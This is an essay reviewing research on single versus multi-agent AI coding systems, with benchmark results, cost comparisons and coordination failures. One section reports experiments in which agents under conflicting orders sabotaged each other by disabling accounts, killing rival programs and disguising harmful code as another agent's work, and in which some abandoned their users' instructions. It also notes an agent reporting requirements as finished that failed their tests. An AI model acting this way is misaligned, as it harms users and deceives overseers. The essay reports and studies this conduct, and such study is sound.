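An agent could do worse when building on its own earlier code because that code contains mistakes, or because it is hard to extend even when it works. Better checking would help mainly in the first case. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*. They created SWE-Maintain, which has 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects, and tested five coding systems with two models each. Every system did the second and third tasks twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own.

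The share of new tasks the systems solved was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work. When the earlier tasks' tests also had to pass, the gap grew to 14.0 points. On the first task, where both runs started from the same code, the results differed by only 1.8 points, so random variation explains little of the loss.

Most of the loss came from mistakes already in the code. In 68% of cases, the agent's earlier work was already failing earlier tests when the new task began, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing. When the earlier work passed its tests, the systems did about as well as they did with the developers' code (an estimated 2.7 points better, 95% interval −0.5 to 6.1).

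An agent working on unidiff, a project that reads files listing changes to code, had to make it accept such a list as a string. The agent split the string in a way that lost the line endings, which failed tests it couldn't see. For the next task it reused the same method elsewhere and failed again, although it solved that task when it started from the developers' version of the code. Pan and colleagues recommend running the tests of earlier tasks after every change. Some of the failures inherited from earlier tasks may be harmless differences, since 26% involved missing names or mismatched function signatures. But the share of new tasks that agents solved was still 4.4 points lower when the inherited failures consisted only of wrong behaviour.

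Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found maintainability problems even when the agent's code passed its tests. Their method, CodeThread, removes the bodies of some functions from a real project and has an agent rewrite them. They keep the result only if it passes the project's existing tests and doesn't already solve the next task. An agent then attempts that task on both the rewritten code and the human original. They drew 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks and used four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

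In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents solved fewer tasks on agent-written code, by up to 13.1 points. In the other four, they did as well or better. Each combination was run only once, and the largest gain came from a comparison of 16 tasks.

Changes in how the code handled bad input or errors explained part of the difference. For instance, the human version might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version silently continues with an empty value. A model that traced the failures linked about a fifth of those it examined to such changes. Common measures of code complexity didn't explain the difference.

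These results conflict less than they seem to. A silent change in error handling is a mistake that the existing tests missed, so Patel and colleagues may have measured the effect of incomplete tests. Pan and colleagues describe such a case in a project that reads schedules. An agent made the code work with Python 3 by changing only the lines that its task used, and it passed the tests for two tasks in a row. Code added later relied on the developers' more general repair, and 8 of the 10 tests for the third task failed. The models may matter too, since Cuadron and Gupta used newer ones and found that building on an agent's verified code lowered scores by at most about 4 points. The drop was statistically clear for only three of 11 models.

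### Why better checking isn't enough

Cemri and colleagues report that pipelines with verifiers, such as ChatDev and MetaGPT, generally show fewer failures than systems without them. This suggests that checking helps, although the systems worked on different tasks. But ChatDev has separate review and testing steps and still failed on most of the study's requests, which counts against the idea that weak checking is the main problem. When ChatDev and MetaGPT ran on the same requests with GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 1.56 times as many checking failures but 60–68% fewer failures in the other two categories. Improving the checks alone would leave the failures in those two categories in place, and they make up about three-quarters of all the labels in MAST.

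A verifier can also find a mistake that the programmer agent then fails to repair. In the chain experiment by Cuadron and Gupta, existing tests showed the agents every failed request, which is far more feedback than a reviewer agent could offer. Depending on the agent, 26–55% of the chains were incomplete at the end. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 had up to eight chances to repair each mistake, and more than 40% of the mistakes remained.

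## The view that one strong agent makes the team unnecessary

The agents that Cuadron and Gupta tested worked alone and still left many mistakes unrepaired, so using a single agent doesn't guarantee correct software. The narrower case against teams is that handovers add risk. Each time a role-playing pipeline passes the request from one agent to the next, an agent can drop a requirement, misread a design or carry chat into a file. If one agent with good tools gets about as many programs right, the team adds these risks for little benefit, and designers should remove it rather than reorganise it.

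Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose an agent reads a context C and writes a message M to a colleague that never sees C. A theorem called the data processing inequality then limits what M can reveal about the correct answer Y:

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In principle, an agent that reads only M can't do better than one that reads C and uses it perfectly. Real models use long contexts imperfectly, so Tran and Kiela predict that teams catch up when a single agent handles its context badly, or when the team spends more. On questions that require several facts, they found that one agent matched or beat the teams when both had the same number of reasoning tokens. Programming may differ, because an agent can also learn from running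 the code.

### What a handover can lose

Suppose a request contains 20 requirements, and each of five handovers keeps 95% of those that reach it. The share that survives is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77,

or 15 to 16 of the 20. If the losses are independent, the chance that all 20 survive is below 1%. Each agent has done its own job fairly well, yet almost every program lacks something the user wanted.

The team's 77% figure assumes that each agent sees only the previous agent's version. If the harness also supplies the original request at every step, the last agent can restore what the others dropped, and the losses no longer multiply. A single agent can also miss requirements, and if it misses 5% when it turns the request into code, the team's 77% should be compared with 95%, not 100%.

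*Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of this kind in a mathematics debate. One solver had the correct answer, 55, but the summariser reported only that the three solvers disagreed. In the next round, that solver changed its answer to 28.

*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes Silo-Bench, a set of 1,620 experiments in which each agent held part of a problem. The agents exchanged the right information but often failed to combine it into a correct answer, and clearer messages wouldn't have fixed that.

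### One agent against teams on 15 datasets

Gao and colleagues compared single agents with nine team frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, on 15 datasets. The datasets covered seven kinds of task: writing short pieces of code, building small software projects, mathematics, travel planning, financial analysis, checking claims against documents and planning scientific experiments.

The paper first compares the gains that the frameworks' developers reported using ChatGPT with its own results using Gemini 2.0 Flash. On HumanEval, MetaGPT had raised the score from 67.0% to 87.7%. The paper prints this gain as 10.7 points, but its figures differ by 20.7. With the newer model, a single agent scored 90.2% and MetaGPT scored 93.2%. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the gain from Self-Collaboration fell from 16.0 points to 1.2.

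Different teams of researchers produced the old and new figures, so differences in set-up may explain part of the change. The appendix offers a better test, with one version of Self-Collaboration running on several models. These are the numbers of problems solved in DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science problems:

| Model | One agent | Self-Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 141 | 253 |
| Llama 3 70B | 250 | 477 |
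| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 261 | 356 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 332 | 449 |
| GPT-4o | 504 | 473 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 629 | 623 |

The team helped all four models that did poorly alone and neither of the two that did well. The pattern doesn't always hold, since the smallest Llama model solved slightly fewer HumanEval problems with the team than alone. Gao and colleagues couldn't reproduce the gains originally claimed for Self-Collaboration, so they rewrote its prompts and removed the tester, which had added little.

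MetaGPT did much worse than a single agent when both used GPT-4o. It solved 130 of HumanEval's 164 problems, against 152 for the model alone, and 170 of the DS-1000 problems, against 504. MetaGPT's routine is meant for whole projects, and fitting it to short problems may explain some of the gap. But MetaGPT also did far worse than the plain model in E2EDev, which used whole applications.

On the programming sets, the teams also used 4.4 to 14.8 times as many input tokens as one agent and 2.1 to 9.0 times as many output tokens.

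In another comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro working alone solved 24 of the 30 small programs from ProgramDev, while ChatDev solved 10 and MetaGPT 11. But the teams' results came from traces that Cemri and colleagues had already recorded with other models (GPT-4o for ChatDev), so the gap reflects the difference in models as well as the effect of using a team.

In tests where the single agent and the team used the same model, both had the same outcome on about 80% of problems. Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest step usually decides the result. One agent can handle an easy problem, and if the model can't do the hardest step of a problem, dividing up the rest doesn't help. They also found that other agents sometimes made the coder's job harder, for instance by listing so many unusual inputs that the list spoiled a simple function. Cutting the analyst's message short before the coder read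 it showed that only about the first quarter contributed to accuracy.

The main exception was AIME, a set of difficult competition math problems. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, a debate between agents raised the score from 25.0% to 38.3%, at about 20 times the cost. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, one agent solved 53 of the 60 problems and the debating team solved 55.

Gao and colleagues propose using a team only where it is likely to help. In "routing", a model rates each request's difficulty and sends easy ones to a single agent and hard ones to a team. On a mixture of school and competition mathematics problems, routing was 2% more accurate than always using the team, at half the cost.

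In a "cascade", every request goes to a single agent first, and the team takes over only if a check rejects the result. If the single agent fails on a share f of requests, the average cost is

cost of one agent + f × cost of the team.

On HumanEval, the cascade used 517 + 0.098 × 2,101 ≈ 722 tokens per problem, with output tokens counted double because they cost more. It scored 94.5%, compared with 93.3% for the team at nearly three times the cost. But the cascade succeeded whenever either system was right because it checked answers with the benchmark's own tests, which a pipeline writing a new program doesn't have.

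### Why the budgets have to match

In a hypothetical test of 100 programs, a single agent spends $1 per program and gets 60 right, while a team spends $4 per program and gets 75 right. The team scores higher, but each correct program costs $5.33, compared with $1.67 for the single agent.

For the team's $4, the single agent could also try each program four times. If the attempts were independent and a reliable test could pick out a correct one, it would succeed on

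1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 97%

of them. Without such a test, choosing an attempt at random would leave it at 60%. Repeated attempts also tend to fail on the same programs, so the real figure would usually lie somewhere between. A comparison that ignores the budget can therefore credit teamwork with a gain that extra attempts would have produced.

Cost per agent can also mislead, because the user pays for the total. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of teams that build web applications, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total tokens still rose with each added agent.

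Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this problem in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using the same tools, prompts and maximum number of reasoning rounds. In one kind of team, the agents worked independently and a program joined their answers. The others had a coordinator, discussion among equals, or both. The study covered 260 combinations of model, benchmark and structure.

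On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, single agents solved 52.2% on average. Team scores ranged from 44.4% for independent agents to 51.1% for a coordinator with discussion. Each combination covered only 20 problems, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Still, the results show no sign that a team helps with this kind of repair.

The effects were much larger elsewhere. In financial research, a coordinated team scored 63.1%, against 34.9% for one agent, because its agents could look into company filings, news and operations at the same time. In a Minecraft crafting task, where every step depends on the one before, all the teams did worse than one agent, with scores of 17.0% to 34.6% against 56.8%. One agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it, while the team assigned separate agents to research the recipe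 and check an inventory that all the agents could already see.

Kim and colleagues infer from these results that adding agents tends to lower the score once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The exact threshold is doubtful because it depends on an estimated effect of team size that they couldn't distinguish from zero. One kind of team also did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks where the single agent already scored 62.9%. How equal the budgets were is also unclear, since they report elsewhere that the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent.

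Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) ran a closer test for programming in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* They gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex 30 random tasks from each of two benchmarks. In NL2Repo, the agent builds a Python library from a written description. In ProgramBench, it gets a finished program that it can run but whose source it can't read, and must write one that behaves the same way. Codex either worked alone or could start subagents, which are other agents that do part of the job and report back. The score is the average share of hidden tests passed.

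| Benchmark and model | Score alone | Score with subagents | Cost alone | Cost with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

Subagents raised the score every time, but only slightly, and one task accounts for more than half of the largest gain. Two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task typically differed by about seven points.

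Lyu and colleagues also saved the work every few minutes, which let them compare the runs at the same cost. At a cost of $3 on NL2Repo, the single agent scored 67.1% and the version with subagents 31.5%. That comparison puts the subagents at a disadvantage, because they had not yet finished and combined their work. But a single agent matched or beat them at nearly every budget it could use, and they needed about four times its average cost to score higher.

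### Job titles and delegated subtasks

A Codex agent with subagents is quite different from ChatDev, which fixes its roles and steps before a request arrives. In Codex, a lead agent reads the full request, decides whether to delegate anything, and gives each subagent a bounded piece of work, such as one command of a larger program. The lead then combines the results. Work usually goes out to a subagent once and comes back once.

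This arrangement still has coordination problems, but few of them involve lost requirements. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 tasks with and without subagents, keeping the model and time limit the same. They examined all 1,062 runs in which subagents were available and found 804 instances of failed coordination. Only 23 involved incomplete instructions to a subagent, and only one involved a summary that lost information between agents. The most common problem, with 213 instances, was agents writing to the same files or folders at once. In another 154, the lead agent started more work than it could finish within the run's limits.

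In one such run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes, its lead agent handed 22 commands to 20 subagents and waited for all of them to finish. Only two had reported back when time ran out. The lead agent never combined or tested the work, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

The five-handover example therefore fits a chain of role-players better than a lead with subagents. However, an annotator can spot two agents overwriting a file more easily than a requirement that the lead never mentioned, so the count may understate how often requirements are lost this way.

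Letting agents talk more doesn't seem to help either. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) built teams with one lead and several workers, then added a tool for sending messages during the work. Scores stayed about the same with the two stronger models and fell by 4.4 to 7.1 points with the weakest. Most messages were progress reports to a lead that would receive the workers' results anyway.

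### Where extra agents help

Defenders of teams argue that dividing a large job lets agents specialise and gives each one less to track, a case Rasheed and colleagues make in their review. Agents can also work at the same time, start with uncluttered contexts and check each other's work. How much these advantages matter depends heavily on the size of the task.

In experiments by Li and colleagues, subagents did not improve results on small repairs and sometimes made them much worse. On SWE-bench Verified, Codex solved 71% of tasks with or without subagents, while Claude Code fell from 83% to 59% and Kimi Code from 77% to 59%. On LoopsBench, where agents make a long series of dependent changes to a project, all three passed more tests with subagents, by 2.9 to 6.0 percentage points. Claude Code completed six of the 28 tasks with subagents, up from two without them. Across all the benchmarks,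 subagents raised average token use to between 1.41 and 3.31 times the level without them, depending on the product. Despite the parallel work, the average run took longer with subagents in 14 of 15 combinations of product and benchmark.

Samway and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for teams. On all 200 ProgramBench tasks, their teams beat single agents, at three to seven times the cost. The single agent never received the team's budget, so some of the gain may come from spending more. They also tested workers restricted to one part of the job at a time. When workers only explored the original program and planned, and the lead wrote and tested all the code, the result was the same as when workers were used throughout, at half the cost. Cheap models were useful for this exploration but lowered the score when they wrote code. The advantage of planning depends on the task. On Commit0,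 which supplies the file layout and empty functions, workers helped most by writing code.

A single agent can get some of the benefits of a team. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.8 points and its cost by 275%. Lyu and colleagues then gave a single agent a short instruction to explore the original program before writing anything, which raised the score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%. The median gain was only 1.3 points, so a few tasks account for most of the improvement. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the instruction didn't help and subagents added only 2.8 points, perhaps because the newer model already checked its work for longer.

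A single agent can also be given a fresh context. After an agent had worked for 8 to 12 hours, Lyu and colleagues either let it continue its conversation or gave the same code to an agent with an empty context. The fresh agent made faster progress over the first hour in all six comparisons, although the final scores were usually close.

Independent review is a weaker reason to prefer a team than it may seem. In *When Single Agent Is Enough*, Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026) found that single agents did about as well as teams of specialised reviewers, and sometimes better, at writing review comments and improving code in response to them.

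Very long programming jobs are the best remaining case for a team. One of Lyu and colleagues' tasks was to rebuild delta, a program for viewing differences between files. In runs lasting many hours, subagents scored clearly higher than a single agent, even at equal cost. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the single agent wrote all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team divided its code among 22 files. Dividing the code may have made the program easier to extend, but the researchers ran each set-up only once for this comparison and didn't test the effect of file structure separately.

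Agents also had to rebuild the interpreter for Lua, a programming language, and there the division of work failed. The lead agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Some library functions needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent was assigned to provide that access. As a result, the team failed 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed.

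## Do stronger models remove the failures?

The agents that rebuilt Lua ran on far stronger models than the first ChatDev runs, yet they still left a necessary piece of work with no agent responsible for it. This fits Cemri and colleagues' conjecture that better models alone won't remove the failures they catalogued. The most direct test is to keep the framework and tasks fixed and change only the model. The same failures should persist if the conjecture is right, and fade as models improve if weak models are the cause.

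Such a test can mislead in both directions. A strong model may make up for a bad design, for instance by asking about a requirement that the harness never passed on. A failure may also persist in a sound design because newer models haven't improved at a particular skill.

### The same pipelines with different models

Cemri and colleagues ran MetaGPT on 100 programming requests with both GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o had 39% fewer system-design failures and also fewer misalignment failures between agents. Both models had many checking failures, though GPT-4o had slightly fewer. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, nine months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a newer model doesn't always fail less. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may be better at following instructions or at the "social reasoning" that collaboration requires.

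They also ran both pipelines with two open models, CodeLlama 7B from 2023 and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B from 2024. Each combination had 100 runs. These are the total numbers of failure labels in each category:

| Category | ChatDev, CodeLlama | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 361 | 230 | 304 | 51 |
| Misalignment between agents | 279 | 34 | 139 | 32 |
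| Checking | 161 | 29 | 137 | 130 |
| All | 801 | 293 | 580 | 213 |

ChatDev and MetaGPT each had 63% fewer failure labels with Qwen than with CodeLlama. With either model, MetaGPT had 27–28% fewer than ChatDev. The model therefore mattered more than the framework here, but Qwen is also more than four times the size of CodeLlama and over a year newer. The framework might have mattered more if the two models had been similar in strength.

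Some failures became much rarer with the better model. ChatDev's agents drifted away from the task in 76 runs with CodeLlama and 9 with Qwen, and conversations that restarted for no reason fell from 50 to 2. In MetaGPT, though, the total number of checking failures hardly changed. The number of runs that ended too early even rose from 26 to 47, perhaps because CodeLlama failed to recognise when to stop in 76 runs, which left fewer that could end early.

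Two failures that were common in ChatDev with CodeLlama and Qwen were much less common with GPT-4o. ChatDev's agents repeated finished steps in 97 runs with CodeLlama and 96 with Qwen, and they didn't recognise when to stop in 97 and 94 runs respectively. In MetaGPT, agents using the same Qwen model repeated steps in only 35 runs and didn't recognise when to stop in 3, which suggests that ChatDev's design contributes to both failures. But in the 30 earlier ChatDev runs with GPT-4o, only a fifth had repeated steps, and two had trouble stopping. The requests weren't the same, which may account for some of the difference, but comparing two models may not be enough to show that a failure is independent of the model.

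These counts have other limits. Nobody checked whether the 400 programs from the open models worked. In a test, the model that assigned the labels found 77% of the failures that human experts had marked, and 83% of its labels were correct. All the models are old by now.

The E2EDev test, which measured success directly, included a slightly newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5 from October 2025. ChatDev met about four times as many requirements with Haiku as with the smallest Qwen model, but MetaGPT failed almost completely with every model.

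Nobody appears to have published results for ChatDev or MetaGPT with a model from 2026. Evidence about current models comes from other multi-agent set-ups, which differ from role-playing pipelines but often fail in similar ways.

### Broken code and stray text

Code that doesn't run seems to have become a much smaller problem. *Take It From Here* (2026) has coding agents using models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 take over an existing software project. In one condition, the agents submitted 219 pieces of work. Of these, 184 (84%) built correctly and passed regression checks, which test whether existing features still work, but failed the test for the task itself.

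Better models are only part of the reason for this. Current coding agents usually write files through tool calls, and they can compile or run a program before they submit it, which ChatDev's programmer can't do. Models and harnesses improved over the same years, and no experiment has separated their effects on syntax errors.

The evidence that stronger models remove stray text and formatting errors is weaker still. Leaked text doesn't always stop a program from building, so it may persist even when few builds break. In Lee and Kang's tests, the larger models were worse than the small ones at writing docstrings that contain triple quotation marks. A strong model probably puts fewer greetings into source files than GPT-3.5 did, but no study has counted leaked text in the same pipeline across several generations of models.

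Claude models have improved only slowly as reviewers. In the review experiment by Cuadron and Gupta, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 5% of the wrong implementations, Opus 5 caught 11% and Opus 5.5 caught 23%.

### Facts that only one agent knows

A role-playing pipeline can fail because one agent lacks information that another has. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that isolates this problem. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted for one. The facts that all four shared favoured the worse option, but individual agents also held facts that should have led the group to choose the better one.

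Over 400 rounds per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups using other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, even with a weaker model, so the weaker groups could have judged the evidence correctly if they had pooled it.

This is the best evidence that a stronger model can overcome a failure of communication, because only the model changed. Dividing the information still hurt the groups' decisions, since Mythos 5 groups chose wrongly about 15% of the time.

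*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests a similar skill in software development. An agent joins a simulated engineering organisation with 26 colleagues and receives one of 101 assignments, each in a different real project. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the setup in more detail. The agent starts with an introduction of about 200 words. On average, six colleagues hold requirements it needs, and it must also search documents, old chats and a project board. It has eight hours to find out what to build, write and test the code, and leave a handover note. The reference solutions add an average of nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files. An assignment counts as complete only if every test passes.

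| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged zero messages to its colleagues and obtained only about 2% of the requirements they held.

Stronger models clearly do better here, but they can pass a high share of tests and still finish very few assignments. Small failure rates compound, so an agent that meets each of ten independent requirements 93% of the time completes only about half of its assignments.

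Scattered requirements explain only part of the shortfall. When GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving received all the requirements at the start, their test pass rates rose by about 16 percentage points, but they did not complete more assignments.

Claude Opus 5.5 did ask for clarification, in MAST's terms, and sent 93% of its first questions to the right person, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason is that it never asked again in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. It also neglected requirements it knew about, which accounted for 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could link to a requirement. Of the 826 requirements it reported as finished, 255 failed their tests.

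These figures have limitations. GPT-5.6 Terra played all the colleagues, and real colleagues might answer differently. GPT-6 Astra classified the agents' behaviour, and the detailed analysis covers only one model. The test included no model from the time of the first ChatDev runs, so it shows that the failures persist but not how much they have declined.

Agents do seem to ask for missing information when the task gives them a clear way to ask. In another condition of *Take It From Here*, agents in 86 runs chose an option to request clarification and wrote no code.

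*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) reports much higher completion rates for office work. Each of its 56 tests simulates a nine-hour workday with 15 colleagues, nine business systems and a company handbook. The agent must finish all its duties, including a project with parts that only colleagues can do, without taking any prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, so the best models can usually coordinate a full day's work, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. These results can't be compared directly with those for software development, where an agent must also write thousands of lines of correct code.

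### Edits that clash

Stronger models have helped less when two agents change the same code without seeing each other's instructions. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues built 155 tasks to study this for *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026). In one illustration, one developer wants a list's sorting to ignore case, and another wants an option to sort it in descending order. Their agents both rewrite the same line. Each version works alone, but a simple merge of the two fails.

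They call such requests "contradictory", although a careful programmer can satisfy both. In "complementary" tasks, the agents write separate parts that must fit together, such as a function and the code that uses its result. The researchers gave both requests to one agent, then gave one request each to two agents that worked at the same time and didn't know about each other. The figures show how often the final code satisfied both requests, with averages for three open models in two harnesses:

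| Task and model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory, Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 16% |
| Contradictory, open models | 60% | 19% |
| Complementary, Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 57% |
| Complementary, open models | 72% | 53% |

On the complementary tasks, Opus 4.8 beat the open models by 14 points when one agent had both requests. With two agents, its lead shrank to 4 points. The organisational view predicts this, since an agent with more programming skill still doesn't know about a request it has never seen.

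Missing information explains only part of the loss, however. Telling an agent that another agent existed made no significant difference, and letting the agents message each other recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents usually discussed the right part of the code, but they read messages too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. Better models might reduce these failures of behaviour. When the agents took turns, they succeeded in around half of the cases.

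Mediratta and colleagues chose tasks in which separate solutions would fail, so the drop doesn't measure how often clashes occur in ordinary work. The pattern agrees with CooperBench, an earlier test described in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, in which the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when they worked in pairs. ChatDev largely avoids this kind of clash because only one agent edits the program at a time.

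Models working alone also have trouble keeping separate pieces of code consistent, though working in a team can add to these mistakes. Sun (2026), in *CrossSWE*, tested five models on 171 real changes that had to span more than one code repository. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, completed 58.48% of them. The most common failure, at 44.2%, was a mismatch between repositories.

Anthropic varied the model and how the agents were organised in a larger experiment. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. One prompt told the agents to form teams. Another prescribed the teams, such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers. A third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. These changes made little difference, and all three prompts led to bad games that had baffling interfaces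 and didn't run at human speed.

The choice of model had a large effect on whether agents could combine their work. Agents submitted changes as pull requests, which are proposals to merge them into the shared program. In groups of 80, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged few, often because the changes conflicted. Agents using newer models merged most of theirs. Those using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so by rarely editing each other's files, and only those using Sonnet 5 merged often while also doing real work on shared files.

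The experiment is evidence against job titles and reporting lines being the main problem, at least when they exist only in the prompt and the harness doesn't enforce them. The games stayed bad even though the merging improved, so fewer clashes don't guarantee better software.

### Conflicting orders and identical choices

Some conflicts between agents come from their instructions. In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model conflicting orders. Each had four hours to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. The agents worked on separate machines and initially didn't know about each other.

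With every model, agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They disabled accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised harmful code as another agent's work. Outcomes differed sharply over 120 runs per model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, in which all the agents agreed to stop or settle the matter some other way. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or didn't end at all.

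Some Mythos 5 agents committed serious misconduct before reaching a truce, first winning by force and then undoing the damage. In several other runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. No model could have carried out all three orders, so the stronger model limited the harm from a bad set-up but did not remove its cause. The agents that handled the conflict best cleaned up and asked for a human to intervene.

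Agents that share a model also tend to make the same choices. When 30 of them started building a game at the same moment, 18 named their branch (a separate line of work on the code) "mvp-game-loop". In one run of a test with a limited job queue, agents sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

Anthropic doesn't break these results down by model, so the results can't show whether stronger models have the problem less often. There is little reason to expect greater ability alone to fix it, since copies of a better model with the same context would still tend to make similar choices. Giving the copies different instructions or an agreed naming rule would address the cause more directly.

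Anthropic concludes that greater intelligence doesn't naturally produce coordination. The experiments with shared code and conflicting orders partly support this, since Opus 4.8 avoided clashes by barely collaborating and the Mythos agents often used force before making peace. But Mythos 5 was much better at pooling information and reaching truces, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim. Better models do reduce some coordination failures, though unevenly.

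### Jobs that groups do well

Groups of agents have done best when one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, review each other's findings and submit them to a separate agent for a final decision. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked alone, each searching an assigned part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens.

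The group found about half of its flaws outside the main directories where the separate agents had to look. Within those directories, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. Both methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so the group's main benefit was a broader search. Its agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, although nobody had assigned them roles. The same arrangement with Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws, which also suggests that the choice of model matters.

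Results on long programming jobs are similar but less certain. Lyu and colleagues repeated their experiments with Claude Opus 5.5, running each set-up only once. Subagents raised the score by at least 17.3 points on delta, the program for comparing files, and by 12.6 points on another task, solar. On a third task, called synthetic, the version with subagents scored 77.4 and the single agent scored 78.5.

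Cursor, the company behind the code editor, used a large group of agents with GPT-5.2 to build a web browser. One of its engineers, Jonas Nelle, told Fortune (2026) that the result was better than anything earlier models could have made, but that he wouldn't yet delete Chrome for it.

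## Can the failures be caught in the generated files?

Stronger models make fewer of these mistakes but still make some, so a pipeline needs to find bad files before it accepts them. One option is a validator, an automatic check of a message or file against stated rules, such as "this file must parse". A validator has a narrower job than ChatDev's reviewer, which judges whether the code is right. Many validators are ordinary programs that use almost no compute, so a harness can run those on every message and save the ones that need more compute for files that pass.

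### From the cheapest check to the dearest

Before writing anything to disk, the harness can check that any tool call in the programmer agent's message has the required fields and that every fenced block is closed. A better check would also compare the lengths of the outer and inner fences, because code can be cut short even when every fence is closed. Lee and Kang ran 19,128 answers from their main test through real code extractors. In 6,663 of them, the fences balanced but the outer fence had no more backticks than one inside it. Even an extractor that follows the Markdown standard cut the code short in 99.7% of these answers.

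Such faults are much rarer in ordinary use. Across 16 models, Lee and Kang found them in 1.97% of 3,798 answers to real users' requests for Markdown documents. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a slide presentation, and an extractor would have recovered about half of it. Even a correctly formatted message can have a remark in its code field, so the harness also has to check the files.

The next check compares each file name with the plan. MetaGPT's architect lists the files before the engineer starts, so this takes one lookup per file. It would have flagged many of MetaGPT's failures in E2EDev, where the engineer ignored the architect's file structure. It would also stop a parser from turning the end of a sentence into a file called "loop", or an editor from creating files out of labelled examples, as the Cursor user described in *The agent in user mode edits files without accessing them*. But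 the check misses a main.py that contains only a shell command, because the file name is in the plan. It also rejects useful helper files that nobody planned, unless the agents can amend the list.

Parsing is the first check of a file's contents. Python's parser rejects a line that consists of "Looks good", because the grammar doesn't allow two names side by side. The single word "Done" parses, because a name on its own is a valid expression, and Python fails only when it runs the line and finds that nothing is called Done. These are the results for several kinds of leaked text at the top level of a Python file:

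| Leaked line | Does it parse? | Do its names exist? | Does the program run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Looks good` | No | Not checked | No |
| `Done` | Yes | No | No |
| `Status: approved` | Yes | No | Yes, since Python 3.14 |
| `# Looks good` | Yes | No names to check | Yes |
| `"Looks good"` | Yes | No names to check | Yes |

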